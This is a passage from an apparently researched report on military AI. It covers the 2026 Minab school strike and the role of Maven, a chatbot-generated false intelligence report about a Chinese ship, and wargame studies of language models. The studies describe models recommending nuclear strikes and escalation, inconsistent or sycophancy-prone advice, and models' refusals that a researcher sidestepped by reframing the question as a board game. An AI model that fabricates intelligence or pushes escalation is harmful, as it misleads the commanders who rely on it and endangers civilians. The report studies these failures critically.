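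Two former senior commanders believe this focus on AI was a significant reason Hamas surprised Israel on 7 October 2023. An analyst who had found Hamas's plans could not get a meeting with the unit's leaders in time. Their view deserves some weight, but they were on one side of a bitter dispute about the unit's direction, and people ignored analysts' warnings long before AI.

### When everyone uses the same model

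Brittain-Hale and Soldaat also warn of "algorithmic monoculture". If many staffs use the same models, they may all overlook the same things, including an enemy's deception.

Suppose five headquarters look at plywood launchers, and each has a 20% chance of believing they are real. If the five judge independently, the chance that all of them are fooled is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five take their answer from one model with the same 20% error rate, the chance is 1 in 5. The first figure is too low, because officers who share doctrine and intelligence already make similar mistakes. Even so, one headquarters that disagrees can be enough to make the others look again.

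Maven's spread shows that armed forces are adopting the same software, but it doesn't prove that their officers' views are becoming more alike. Two staffs can ask the same model different questions. Sharing a model also has an advantage, because one correction reaches every user. Researchers could test whether a common model narrows thinking by giving the same problem to several staffs, some with the model and some without, and comparing how many distinct plans each group produces.

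### What people do with the time saved

Supporters can reply that the tools give people more time for judgement. A former Israeli officer told the *Post* that image-recognition software had cut a week's work to 30 minutes. An analyst could use the time saved to find out who now lives in a building, and a captain could use it to practise planning a landing unaided. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) similarly argues that in Gaza, Lavender and its companion system the Gospel, which proposes places to strike, might have been a useful first step if there had been enough analysts to investigate every recommendation. The Israeli military goes further and says its tools have made targeting more accurate and reduced harm to civilians.

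Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* accepts that AI can lighten people's mental load, but warns that this also tempts them to hand over their judgement. The outcome depends largely on what the organisation wants to do with the time saved. Israel's former chief of staff, Aviv Kohavi, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the machine produced 100 a day. That is about 730 times as many. If an army expanded its output that much without adding reviewers, a target that once received 40 hours of attention would get about three minutes.

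## What went wrong in the 2026 war with Iran?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The strike was almost certainly American, and US targeting records apparently still listed the building as part of a naval base. That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified the ship's cargo as parts for nuclear weapons. Officials called off the boarding shortly before it was due to begin.

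The school was a target because of an old human mistake that nobody corrected. Trust in AI may have helped the mistake get through the final checks, but the evidence comes from officials describing a review the Pentagon has not published. Four anonymous sources told CNN that in the case of the ship, AI itself produced the false claim.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Associated Press article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that the building was part of the base until the authorities fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade ago. The evidence for what happened next varies in strength.

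| Date | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A wall and separate entrances divide the school from the base | Satellite images |
| By 2017 | The school has an outdoor play area | Satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst records that the building has changed | Anonymous officials |
| Early 2026 | US staff add hundreds of places to lists of possible targets | Press reports |
| 28 February 2026 | The US attacks about 1,000 targets, and a strike destroys the school | Video, satellite images, preliminary US findings |
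| March 2026 | A general from outside Central Command takes over the inquiry | Pentagon officials |
| April 2026 | The general submits a first version of the report | Members of Congress |
| September 2026 | Bloomberg describes the findings of an unpublished review | Anonymous officials |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon will withhold the report until after the November elections | Anonymous sources |

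Air Force Times reported that Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall. A *Washington Post* analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dated the entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and found the play area on Google Earth. The school had a website and was active on social media. According to Albergotti, even a scan of Iranian business listings found it.

One part of the US government apparently knew about the change. An American official told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that this information did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staff. The people who develop targets did not know. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report, the analyst recorded the changes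 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its database entry.

The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies. The problem extends beyond Iran. In the mid-2010s, some of the military's target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

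Old imagery explains only part of the mistake. *The New York Times* reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. The wall, the separate entrances and the play area had all existed for at least two years by then, so the images should have shown enough to raise a doubt, though a playground can look like any other yard in a satellite image. Albergotti's sources say reviewers would have had little reason to suspect anything unless they compared newer images with older ones.

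The building may also have received little attention because of its link to Iran's navy. The New York Times (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically given Iran's navy lower priority than Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. President Trump then made the navy a top priority of the war. An entry that few people had reason to examine for years could have become urgent when analysts already had too much to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a *Washington Post* report that staff added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, but it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

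### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 a.m., and staff at the school decided to send the children home and phoned their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father collected his 10-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions.

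The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound, according to an Associated Press analysis of satellite images. The agency could not establish how many weapons hit the school. Erfan (2026) says in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. That newsletter is openly partisan and relies mainly on Bloomberg's reporting.

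Attacking 1,000 targets in 24 hours means hitting one every 86 seconds on average. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that Claude, the language model then connected to the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. These reports do not establish that Claude chose the school. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* noted at the time that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model. The building had probably been on an American target list for years.

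### Counting the dead

By the evening, doctors at the local hospital estimated that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and later settled on 168. Some early accounts gave higher figures, and *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) gives at least 175.

The most reliable count comes from Airwars, which spent months identifying victims from public information. It identified 157 of the dead by name and estimates that between 157 and 168 people were killed. Of those it named, 123 were children aged 13 or younger and 34 were adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. Airwars estimates that another 95 to 111 people were injured. A United Nations mission also reported 157 deaths.

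The death toll was hard to verify independently because Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and bereaved families feared punishment for speaking. The government also used the deaths for propaganda, with the national football team wearing pins marked "#168" at the World Cup. The official figure may still be correct, and it lies at the top of Airwars' range, but the 157 names are stronger evidence than a total published without a list.

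### What the US government has admitted

President Trump first blamed Iran. He told reporters in the summer that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by late September.

The evidence of American responsibility is nevertheless strong. On 11 March *The New York Times* reported that military investigators had reached a preliminary finding that the United States carried out the strike using outdated targeting data. The official who spoke to the Associated Press said the military knew from the start that it had carried out strikes in the area but took time to verify that one had hit a school.

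Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on such old data shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. The United Nations mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Crootof, a law professor, thinks nobody should face criminal liability for wartime acts unless someone acted wilfully. What the people who approved the target knew, and what they chose not to check, therefore matters legally as well as technically. The inquiry could supply those details.

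A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry to keep it independent. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, members of Congress said the general had submitted an initial version in April and Central Command had held it since. A related intelligence review was also late, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, again citing CNN. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) repeats that account and adds that the report had been nearly finished for months.

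The Pentagon appears not to have published the report by early December. In 2021 it took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to explain how it happened.

### Three explanations

Journalists, officials and researchers have offered three main explanations for the strike. They overlap, but each implies different evidence in the record.

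| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Human error and old data | The wrong entry predates the use of AI, and people missed chances to correct it | Strong support from the 2019 note and the later reviews |
| Over-reliance on AI | Staff checked the target less carefully because they trusted the software | Bloomberg's sources say so, but no logs or review times are public |
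| Institutional neglect | Leaders knew that the records were unreliable and did not fix them | Strong support over many years, but weaker support for recent staff cuts as the decisive cause |

Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, think human error is the more likely explanation. They say the base would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision check that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anybody asked for one.

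Albergotti adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. That may be true of AI set up to search the internet for such sites. But US forces were using Maven, and whatever checks it was running that morning did not prevent the strike on the school.

Bloomberg's account of the unpublished Pentagon review gives AI a larger share of the blame. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in AI as causes. Erfan's summary of the same account adds staff cuts and says the military relied on an AI system for work that used to take analysts hours. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon "blames AI" is an overstatement, because both summaries include AI as one of several causes.

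EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) notes that Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. This does not necessarily contradict Albergotti's sources, because a program that ranks database entries can "recommend" a building that a person entered many years earlier. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but this resolves little of the dispute, because nobody has seriously suggested that Maven launched the missile.

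"Excessive trust in AI" could describe two different failures. An officer may have seen the building in Maven and assumed the software had verified it, which would be automation bias. Or commanders may have decided that with Maven they needed fewer analysts, so nobody had the job of checking the building. Erfan's description fits the second possibility better. Only records of who opened the target's file, for how long and with what instructions could show which failure happened, or whether both did.

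Even a published inquiry might not end the argument. Crootof cites the USS Vincennes as a case of automation bias, writing that the ship's combat system had mislabelled the airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues call it a case of algorithm aversion. Nearly 40 years later, researchers still disagree about whether that crew trusted its machine too much or too little, so one should be careful about using newspaper summaries to diagnose the staff who reviewed Minab.

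### Neglect before and after the cuts

Crootof blames the Pentagon as an institution. From 2022 the department had a plan to reduce civilian harm, partly by using AI tools, and it hired about 166 people to carry it out. Research she cites on more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. In her account, Hegseth then scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the institutions.

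The Associated Press describes less sweeping cuts but links them more directly to the bombing in Minab. It reports that Hegseth greatly reduced the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, who led the center's work on assessing civilian harm, said the cuts stopped it from updating the no-strike lists of protected sites. One former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

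The timing supports part of this argument. An office that was updating no-strike lists might well have found a school with its own website. But Bryant also said the list was already known to be out of date when he worked there. The analyst's note went missing in 2019, and the database entry stayed wrong while the civilian-protection programme was growing. The cuts cannot have created the mistake, but they removed one chance to find it. Nobody has shown that the office would have reached the Minab entry in time.

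Other neglect began much earlier. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that targeting had become a "moribund" career field during two decades of counterterrorism. He could barely find people for these jobs in 2017. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The military even treats as optional one of the most relevant checks, "target vetting", in which analysts confirm that the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping this before the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command did review its targets, but it remains unclear whether it asked for vetting. Knowing this would help a great deal in choosing between the explanations. If analysts vetted the building and passed it, the main problem was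 their evidence or how they read it, but if nobody asked them to, the problem was the decision to skip vetting.

Repeated reviews give little protection if they all rely on the same database entry, as the reviews of the building in Minab may have done.

### Would it have happened without AI?

American forces made similar mistakes before they had Maven or language models. In 2015 a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people. A wrong entry in an old database can lead to a missile strike on a school even when no AI is involved.

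But AI may have affected how many targets the military attacked that morning. Klare notes that critics attributed targeting errors and unnecessary civilian deaths in the war to over-reliance on AI. A longer list includes less important targets, such as a building at a provincial naval base, that a shorter list might have left out. If one entry in 500 is a civilian building wrongly recorded as military, a list of 100 targets has about a one in five chance of including such a building, and a list of 1,000 will include two on average. This suggests that speed made the strike more likely but doesn't prove it, because planners had years to prepare targets for the first day and could have compiled a long list by hand.

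Proper checks were possible despite the speed. If a reviewer needed half an hour per target to compare an old satellite image with a new one and search for the site online, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 people could cover in two 12-hour days. Given what it spent on missiles, the military could presumably have found that many reviewers. The Decoder reports that the *Wall Street Journal* warned during the war that mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

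The public record therefore most strongly supports human error and long neglect as causes. Over-reliance on AI is a plausible further cause, and Bloomberg's sources evidently had some access to the review. It remains unknown how much over-reliance mattered, in particular whether people stopped making a check they would have made without the software.

### What the military changed

Central Command responded to the strike by using more AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system by September. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity, and the command has strengthened its procedures for updating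 planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

These changes address the mistake in Minab fairly directly. Comparing the target with a public map or the school's website could have produced a warning. Some targeting experts had suggested automating such checks against services like Google Maps and having a person review any anomaly.

However, Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school and Central Command removes the building from that day's list, another headquarters may still find the old entry a year later unless somebody also corrects the database. This is close to what happened in 2019, when the analyst's note was saved in one tool but the error remained in the authoritative database.

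Officers may also rely too heavily on the new warnings and take the absence of one as proof that a target is military. How much that matters depends on how many wrong entries the software finds. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, five are civilian buildings, and staff working alone would find two or three of them. If the software flags four and staff stop looking for others, they miss one, which is still an improvement. If it flags only one and they stop looking, they miss four, which is worse than working alone. Neither the military nor Palantir appears to have published how often the new checks succeed. An enemy could also try to mislead the software, for example by creating a web page for a clinic at the address of a headquarters.

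### The report about the Chinese ship

The other case became public in September, when Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring, during the war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

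The report came from an analyst at a special operations command who had asked a chatbot about the ship, using intelligence related to its cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot reportedly drew on both classified intercepts and public information, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then had AI write up the answer in the form that intelligence reports normally take. The familiar format apparently made the claim look like normal analysis.

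The operation was well under way before anyone found the mistake. All four of CNN's sources said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the boarding, officials looked more closely at the report and found that the analyst had produced it with AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

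One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though that is one person's opinion. China might have responded to a boarding by protesting and demanding compensation. But armed Americans would have been climbing onto a Chinese ship during a war, over a false accusation about nuclear weapons, and one frightened sailor could have made things much worse.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN did not specify the ship's destination. The accounts also do not establish whether the chatbot misread the manifest or made up a connection between it and the intercepts. The Pentagon and US Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and no government body has publicly confirmed the story. It is still fairly credible because four sources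 agree on the main events, though they may all have heard about some of those events from the same colleagues.

The analyst made a commission error by accepting a wrong answer and passing it on. The officers who prepared the boarding made a different mistake, because they believed they were reading an analyst's work and so put their trust in a colleague and a familiar format more than in a machine. Studies of automation bias do not measure this kind of trust, because their participants know that the advice comes from AI. A warning about chatbots would not have helped officers who did not know that one had been used.

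The report's subject should have made people more suspicious. Hardly any cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so most alarms about such cargo will be false even if the tool is accurate. The same is true of a detector looking for a few launchers among thousands of vehicles. An officer who reads a single report in the usual format, which doesn't mention how often such alarms are false, could easily think the case is strong.

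Schuler relays CNN's finding that military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. One analyst's carelessness may have caused this report, but other analysts could make the same mistake under the same arrangements. Nobody outside the government knows how many reports written this way were right, or how many were wrong without anyone noticing.

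### Why officials caught one mistake and missed the other

The claim about the ship was new, alarming and likely to bring the United States into conflict with China, so senior people had a reason to ask where the information came from. They also had an opportunity, because the claim concerned a single vessel and a boarding party takes time to assemble. The building in Minab, by contrast, was a routine entry among about 1,000 in a country that the United States was already bombing. It had been on file for years, and nothing about it would have surprised a reviewer.

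The two mistakes also called for different checks. Officials only had to compare the report with its source material to expose the error about the ship, because the chatbot's conclusion did not follow from that material. The same check could have failed in Minab, because a careful officer who traced the target back to its origin would have found the military's official database, which listed the building as belonging to the IRGC. The officer would have needed evidence from another source to learn that it was a school, such as a newer photograph, the school's website or the analyst's forgotten note.

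A rule requiring analysts to mark text written with AI might have stopped the report about the ship much earlier. It would not have kept the school off the list, because a person almost certainly wrote that entry.

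## What advice do language models give in a simulated crisis?

How aggressive a language model is in a simulated crisis depends heavily on how researchers design the simulation. In a game that awarded territory to whichever side escalated more, recent models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of matches. When other researchers asked eight recent models to recommend one of five responses to a crisis, each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers and a nuclear threat in 8% to 22%. Researchers appear not to have published any experiment in which officers handle a crisis with a model's help, so it is unclear how much these tendencies would affect a commander's decision.

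### Tendencies and errors of fact

Suppose the hostile force in the hills fires one rocket into empty water near the port, and an officer asks a language model how to respond. The model may get every fact right and still recommend bombing the launchers when the officer, working alone, would have sent a warning. Proving that a recommendation is too aggressive is harder than using a photograph to prove that a "launcher" is a tractor, because a crisis often has no agreed right answer.

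A planner who defers to the model takes on its tendencies as well as its mistakes. Let *h* be the share of crises in which officers alone would choose force, *m* the share in which the model recommends it, and *d* the share in which officers adopt the model's answer. Officers using the model then choose force in (1 − *d*)*h* + *dm* of crises. If officers alone would choose force in 20% of crises, the model recommends it in 40%, and officers defer in half of all cases, they choose force in 30%. Unlike factual mistakes, which can make force more or less likely, a tendency shifts decisions in the same direction at every headquarters that uses the model.

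*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the US European Command supplying a model with data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. It adds that leaders in a crisis often need to see the situation as their opponent does, or to slow events down until people are calmer.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But as Keating argues, a human in the loop can still act on bad advice. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people overloaded with information may carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in effect leave the model in charge.

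### The first experiments

Rivera's team simulated 14 days of dealings among eight invented countries, with the same language model making every country's decisions in each run. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start) and ran each combination ten times.

All five models escalated at first, and none showed a significant reduction over the two weeks. The increases were often sudden and hard to predict. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat launched nuclear weapons in about 0.2% of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did. Each GPT-3.5 simulation contained almost 600 actions, so in the neutral scenario there was more than one nuclear strike per simulation on average. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions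 and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They gave some of the countries conflicting aims, and no people played the same game for comparison. They suggest that models escalate because scholars of international relations write more about how conflicts grow than about how they shrink, but they did not test this. League and Dawson ran a game between two AI-controlled nuclear powers with a border dispute, and they argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026) that the cause of escalation is still unknown.

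*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts. In the study, 214 national-security experts formed 48 teams and advised an American president during a simulated confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams in the same scenario, with 80 games for each set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose actions about as often as the experts did for 16 of the 21 options, GPT-4 for ten and GPT-4o for nine. With only 48 human teams, the comparison could easily miss moderate differences, so the true agreement may be lower. The models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend letting a new AI weapon select targets automatically.

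Members of the simulated teams made short statements and mostly agreed with each other, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing every member as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the team chose. A staff that used such a model to look for objections to the general's preferred plan would probably have found few. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that even a much better imitation could capture how strange people are.

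### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both leaders stated an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear strike. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulated accidents escalated its lesser nuclear actions. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing badly.

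GPT-5.2 seemed to escalate further and win more often when games had deadlines. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its typical peak on Payne's 1,000-point escalation scale rose from 175 to 900. With so few games, a split of wins this lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects. Still, the increase in escalation was large, and real crises often have deadlines.

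The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated more gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that gained enough won. Conceding usually meant losing territory, so a model trying to win had good reason not to do it. This makes the lack of concessions, which Payne calls "somewhat alarming", less worrying.

The models were also playing characters, and the instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles. This shows that the models differ from each other, but they could all have been calmer if they had been given calmer characters. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) rejects extrapolating to the real world because the scenarios were so extreme, with governments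 often facing a first strike or annihilation.

### Models as advisers

Asking a model to advise a leader rather than play one does not by itself make it cautious. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose rival had no nuclear weapons. Launching always won the game at no risk. The instructions did not mention civilians and said that the leadership expected to win.

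Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Each version was run 30 times. Even when the country was winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in every English run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

The largest test of advice so far is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), in which models have no points to win. It contains 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, half of them about escalation, and the team collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommended one of five actions to a real country: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons, or using them. The team came from the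 think tank CSIS and from Scale AI, a company that has developed military decision systems based on language models. Scale AI says in its announcement of 3 December, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, so its results show how much the task matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
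| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a nuclear-armed state | Every game |
| Touchent | Advise a state that wins by launching | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

The results of Payne's open-ended games may not conflict with the last row, because a model has many chances to launch in each game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of 16-turn games. The other two rows are much harder to reconcile with the last one. In Payne's deadline games, restraint could mean defeat. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed a win at no risk, but GPT-5.2 nearly always recommended launching even when the country would have won without doing so.

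For a headquarters, a model's suggestion to threaten nuclear force is more worrying than a suggestion to launch, because staff are more likely to take the threat seriously as an option. Jensen and colleagues fear that tools that readily suggest such threats could make them seem normal. But they have no human experts' answers to the same scenarios for comparison. If experts would threaten nuclear force in 15% of the scenarios, some of the models would be more cautious than the experts.

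### How the question changes the answer

In the same benchmark, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. In a sample of longer answers, a quarter of those about China mentioned its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

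Adding sentences that said the country's survival was in danger and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. By contrast, instructions that stressed norms strongly reduced escalation in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland and recorded more than 108,000 actions.

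Instructions to a model can have unintended effects. When Lamparth's team added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 more often recommended firing on Chinese vessels, even though one priority was to avoid escalation. Protecting American lives was first on the list and may have influenced the model's advice more.

The language used also affects the advice. In Touchent's game, when the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of English runs and in none of the French or Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 did so in 53% of English runs, 13% of Japanese ones and all of the French ones. Allied British and French officers could therefore get different advice from the same model, and switching models could reverse the difference.

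In a further test, Touchent kept the question in English but told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. The model recommended a launch in 40% of runs without this instruction, 93% when told to reason in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Few officers would expect an instruction to reason in English to affect the advice.

Leaving people out of the description may also affect the advice. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that a simulation's level of abstraction can influence how much moral judgement enters into it. In Touchent's English runs, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning included moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. This doesn't prove that the moral language caused the restraint, but it suggests a simple test for the port, which is to ask for advice with and without the town's 60,000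 people in the description.

### Asking the same question twice

Jensen's team put every question to each model five times, with the options in a random order. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

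The 43% figure sounds worse than it is, because five matching answers is a strict standard. A model that gives its usual answer 80% of the time will give that answer in all five runs only about a third of the time. Still, if five headquarters each asked such a model once, there would be a 67% chance that at least one received an unusual answer (1 − 0.8⁵), and its officers would have no sign that it was unusual.

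Open-ended advice varies as well. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found substantial inconsistency in all five models it tested, and GPT-4 was the most inconsistent. Answers varied less when the question was about a specific incident rather than a whole crisis, probably because fewer responses were reasonable. An officer may therefore get more consistent advice by asking how to respond to a single rocket attack than by asking how to handle the hostile force.

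A model's advice can be consistent but still unsound. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark's escalation scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of them.

### Do models tell officers what they want to hear?

AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with its user. This tendency would be especially harmful in a headquarters where everyone knows which plan the general prefers, because the model's agreement would look like an independent second opinion.

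None of these crisis studies measured whether an opinion stated in the question changes a model's advice. Jensen's team came close by including a local official's opinion in the scenarios on arms control and on acquiring nuclear weapons, but every question in those scenarios contained an opinion, so there were no answers without one for comparison.

The nearest evidence comes from business. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised on 2,000 invented investment decisions in which a vice-president proposed either committing more money to an earlier choice or changing course. The model rarely deferred to a vice-president who wanted to commit more, agreeing in 5.6% of cases after good results and in none after bad results.

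The published totals imply that, after good results, the model favoured committing more money in 86% of cases when the vice-president wanted to change course. The advice was not independent judgement, because the vice-president's opinion strongly influenced it in the opposite direction. A general who received such advice might mistake the disagreement for careful analysis. Researchers could run the same check in a simulated crisis by telling the model in half of the runs that the general wants to strike, and in the other half that the general wants to negotiate.

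### Are newer models different?

AI companies have since replaced all the models in the 2024 studies and most of those in the 2026 ones. No published crisis test covers every generation, so any trend is uncertain. GPT-4 was much less violent than GPT-3.5 in Rivera's simulation, but it matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did in Lamparth's. Inconsistent answers were a problem in both 2024 and 2026.

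Some newer models sound peaceful. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six of them the same four exercises that groups of American students had done, on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models mostly justified their choices by citing stability, cooperation and lower risk. One of the six was GPT-5.2, which threatened nuclear war in a separate exercise, so how cooperative a model sounds can vary from one exercise to another.

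The models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round ones. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. In the second round, most of the models were hardly better than chance at predicting the students' choices. This mismatch does not make the models' choices worse, since the students were not necessarily right. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation during a game is not unique to machines.

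Armed forces also rarely use a model as the company sells it. They add their own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each customized system separately.

### From a game to a headquarters

In a real headquarters, planners check whether a model's suggested course of action is acceptable, lawyers review it, and the commander can reject it. Almost any officer would reject an unprovoked nuclear strike. A slight preference for bombing a launcher over sending a warning is much more likely to pass this review, because a reasonable officer might propose either.

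The strength of this filter depends on the staff's rules and habits. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The false report about the Chinese ship led to preparations for a boarding before anyone intervened.

Groups do not always correct a hasty first impression. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Wayne and colleagues in which groups at first judged an adversary to be more determined than individuals did, and then changed their minds less in response to new information. If a model's first summary exaggerates the enemy's resolve, staff discussion could make that view harder to change.

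A direct test would give some staffs a model's advice during a simulated crisis, withhold it from others and compare their decisions. The closest studies each lack part of this:

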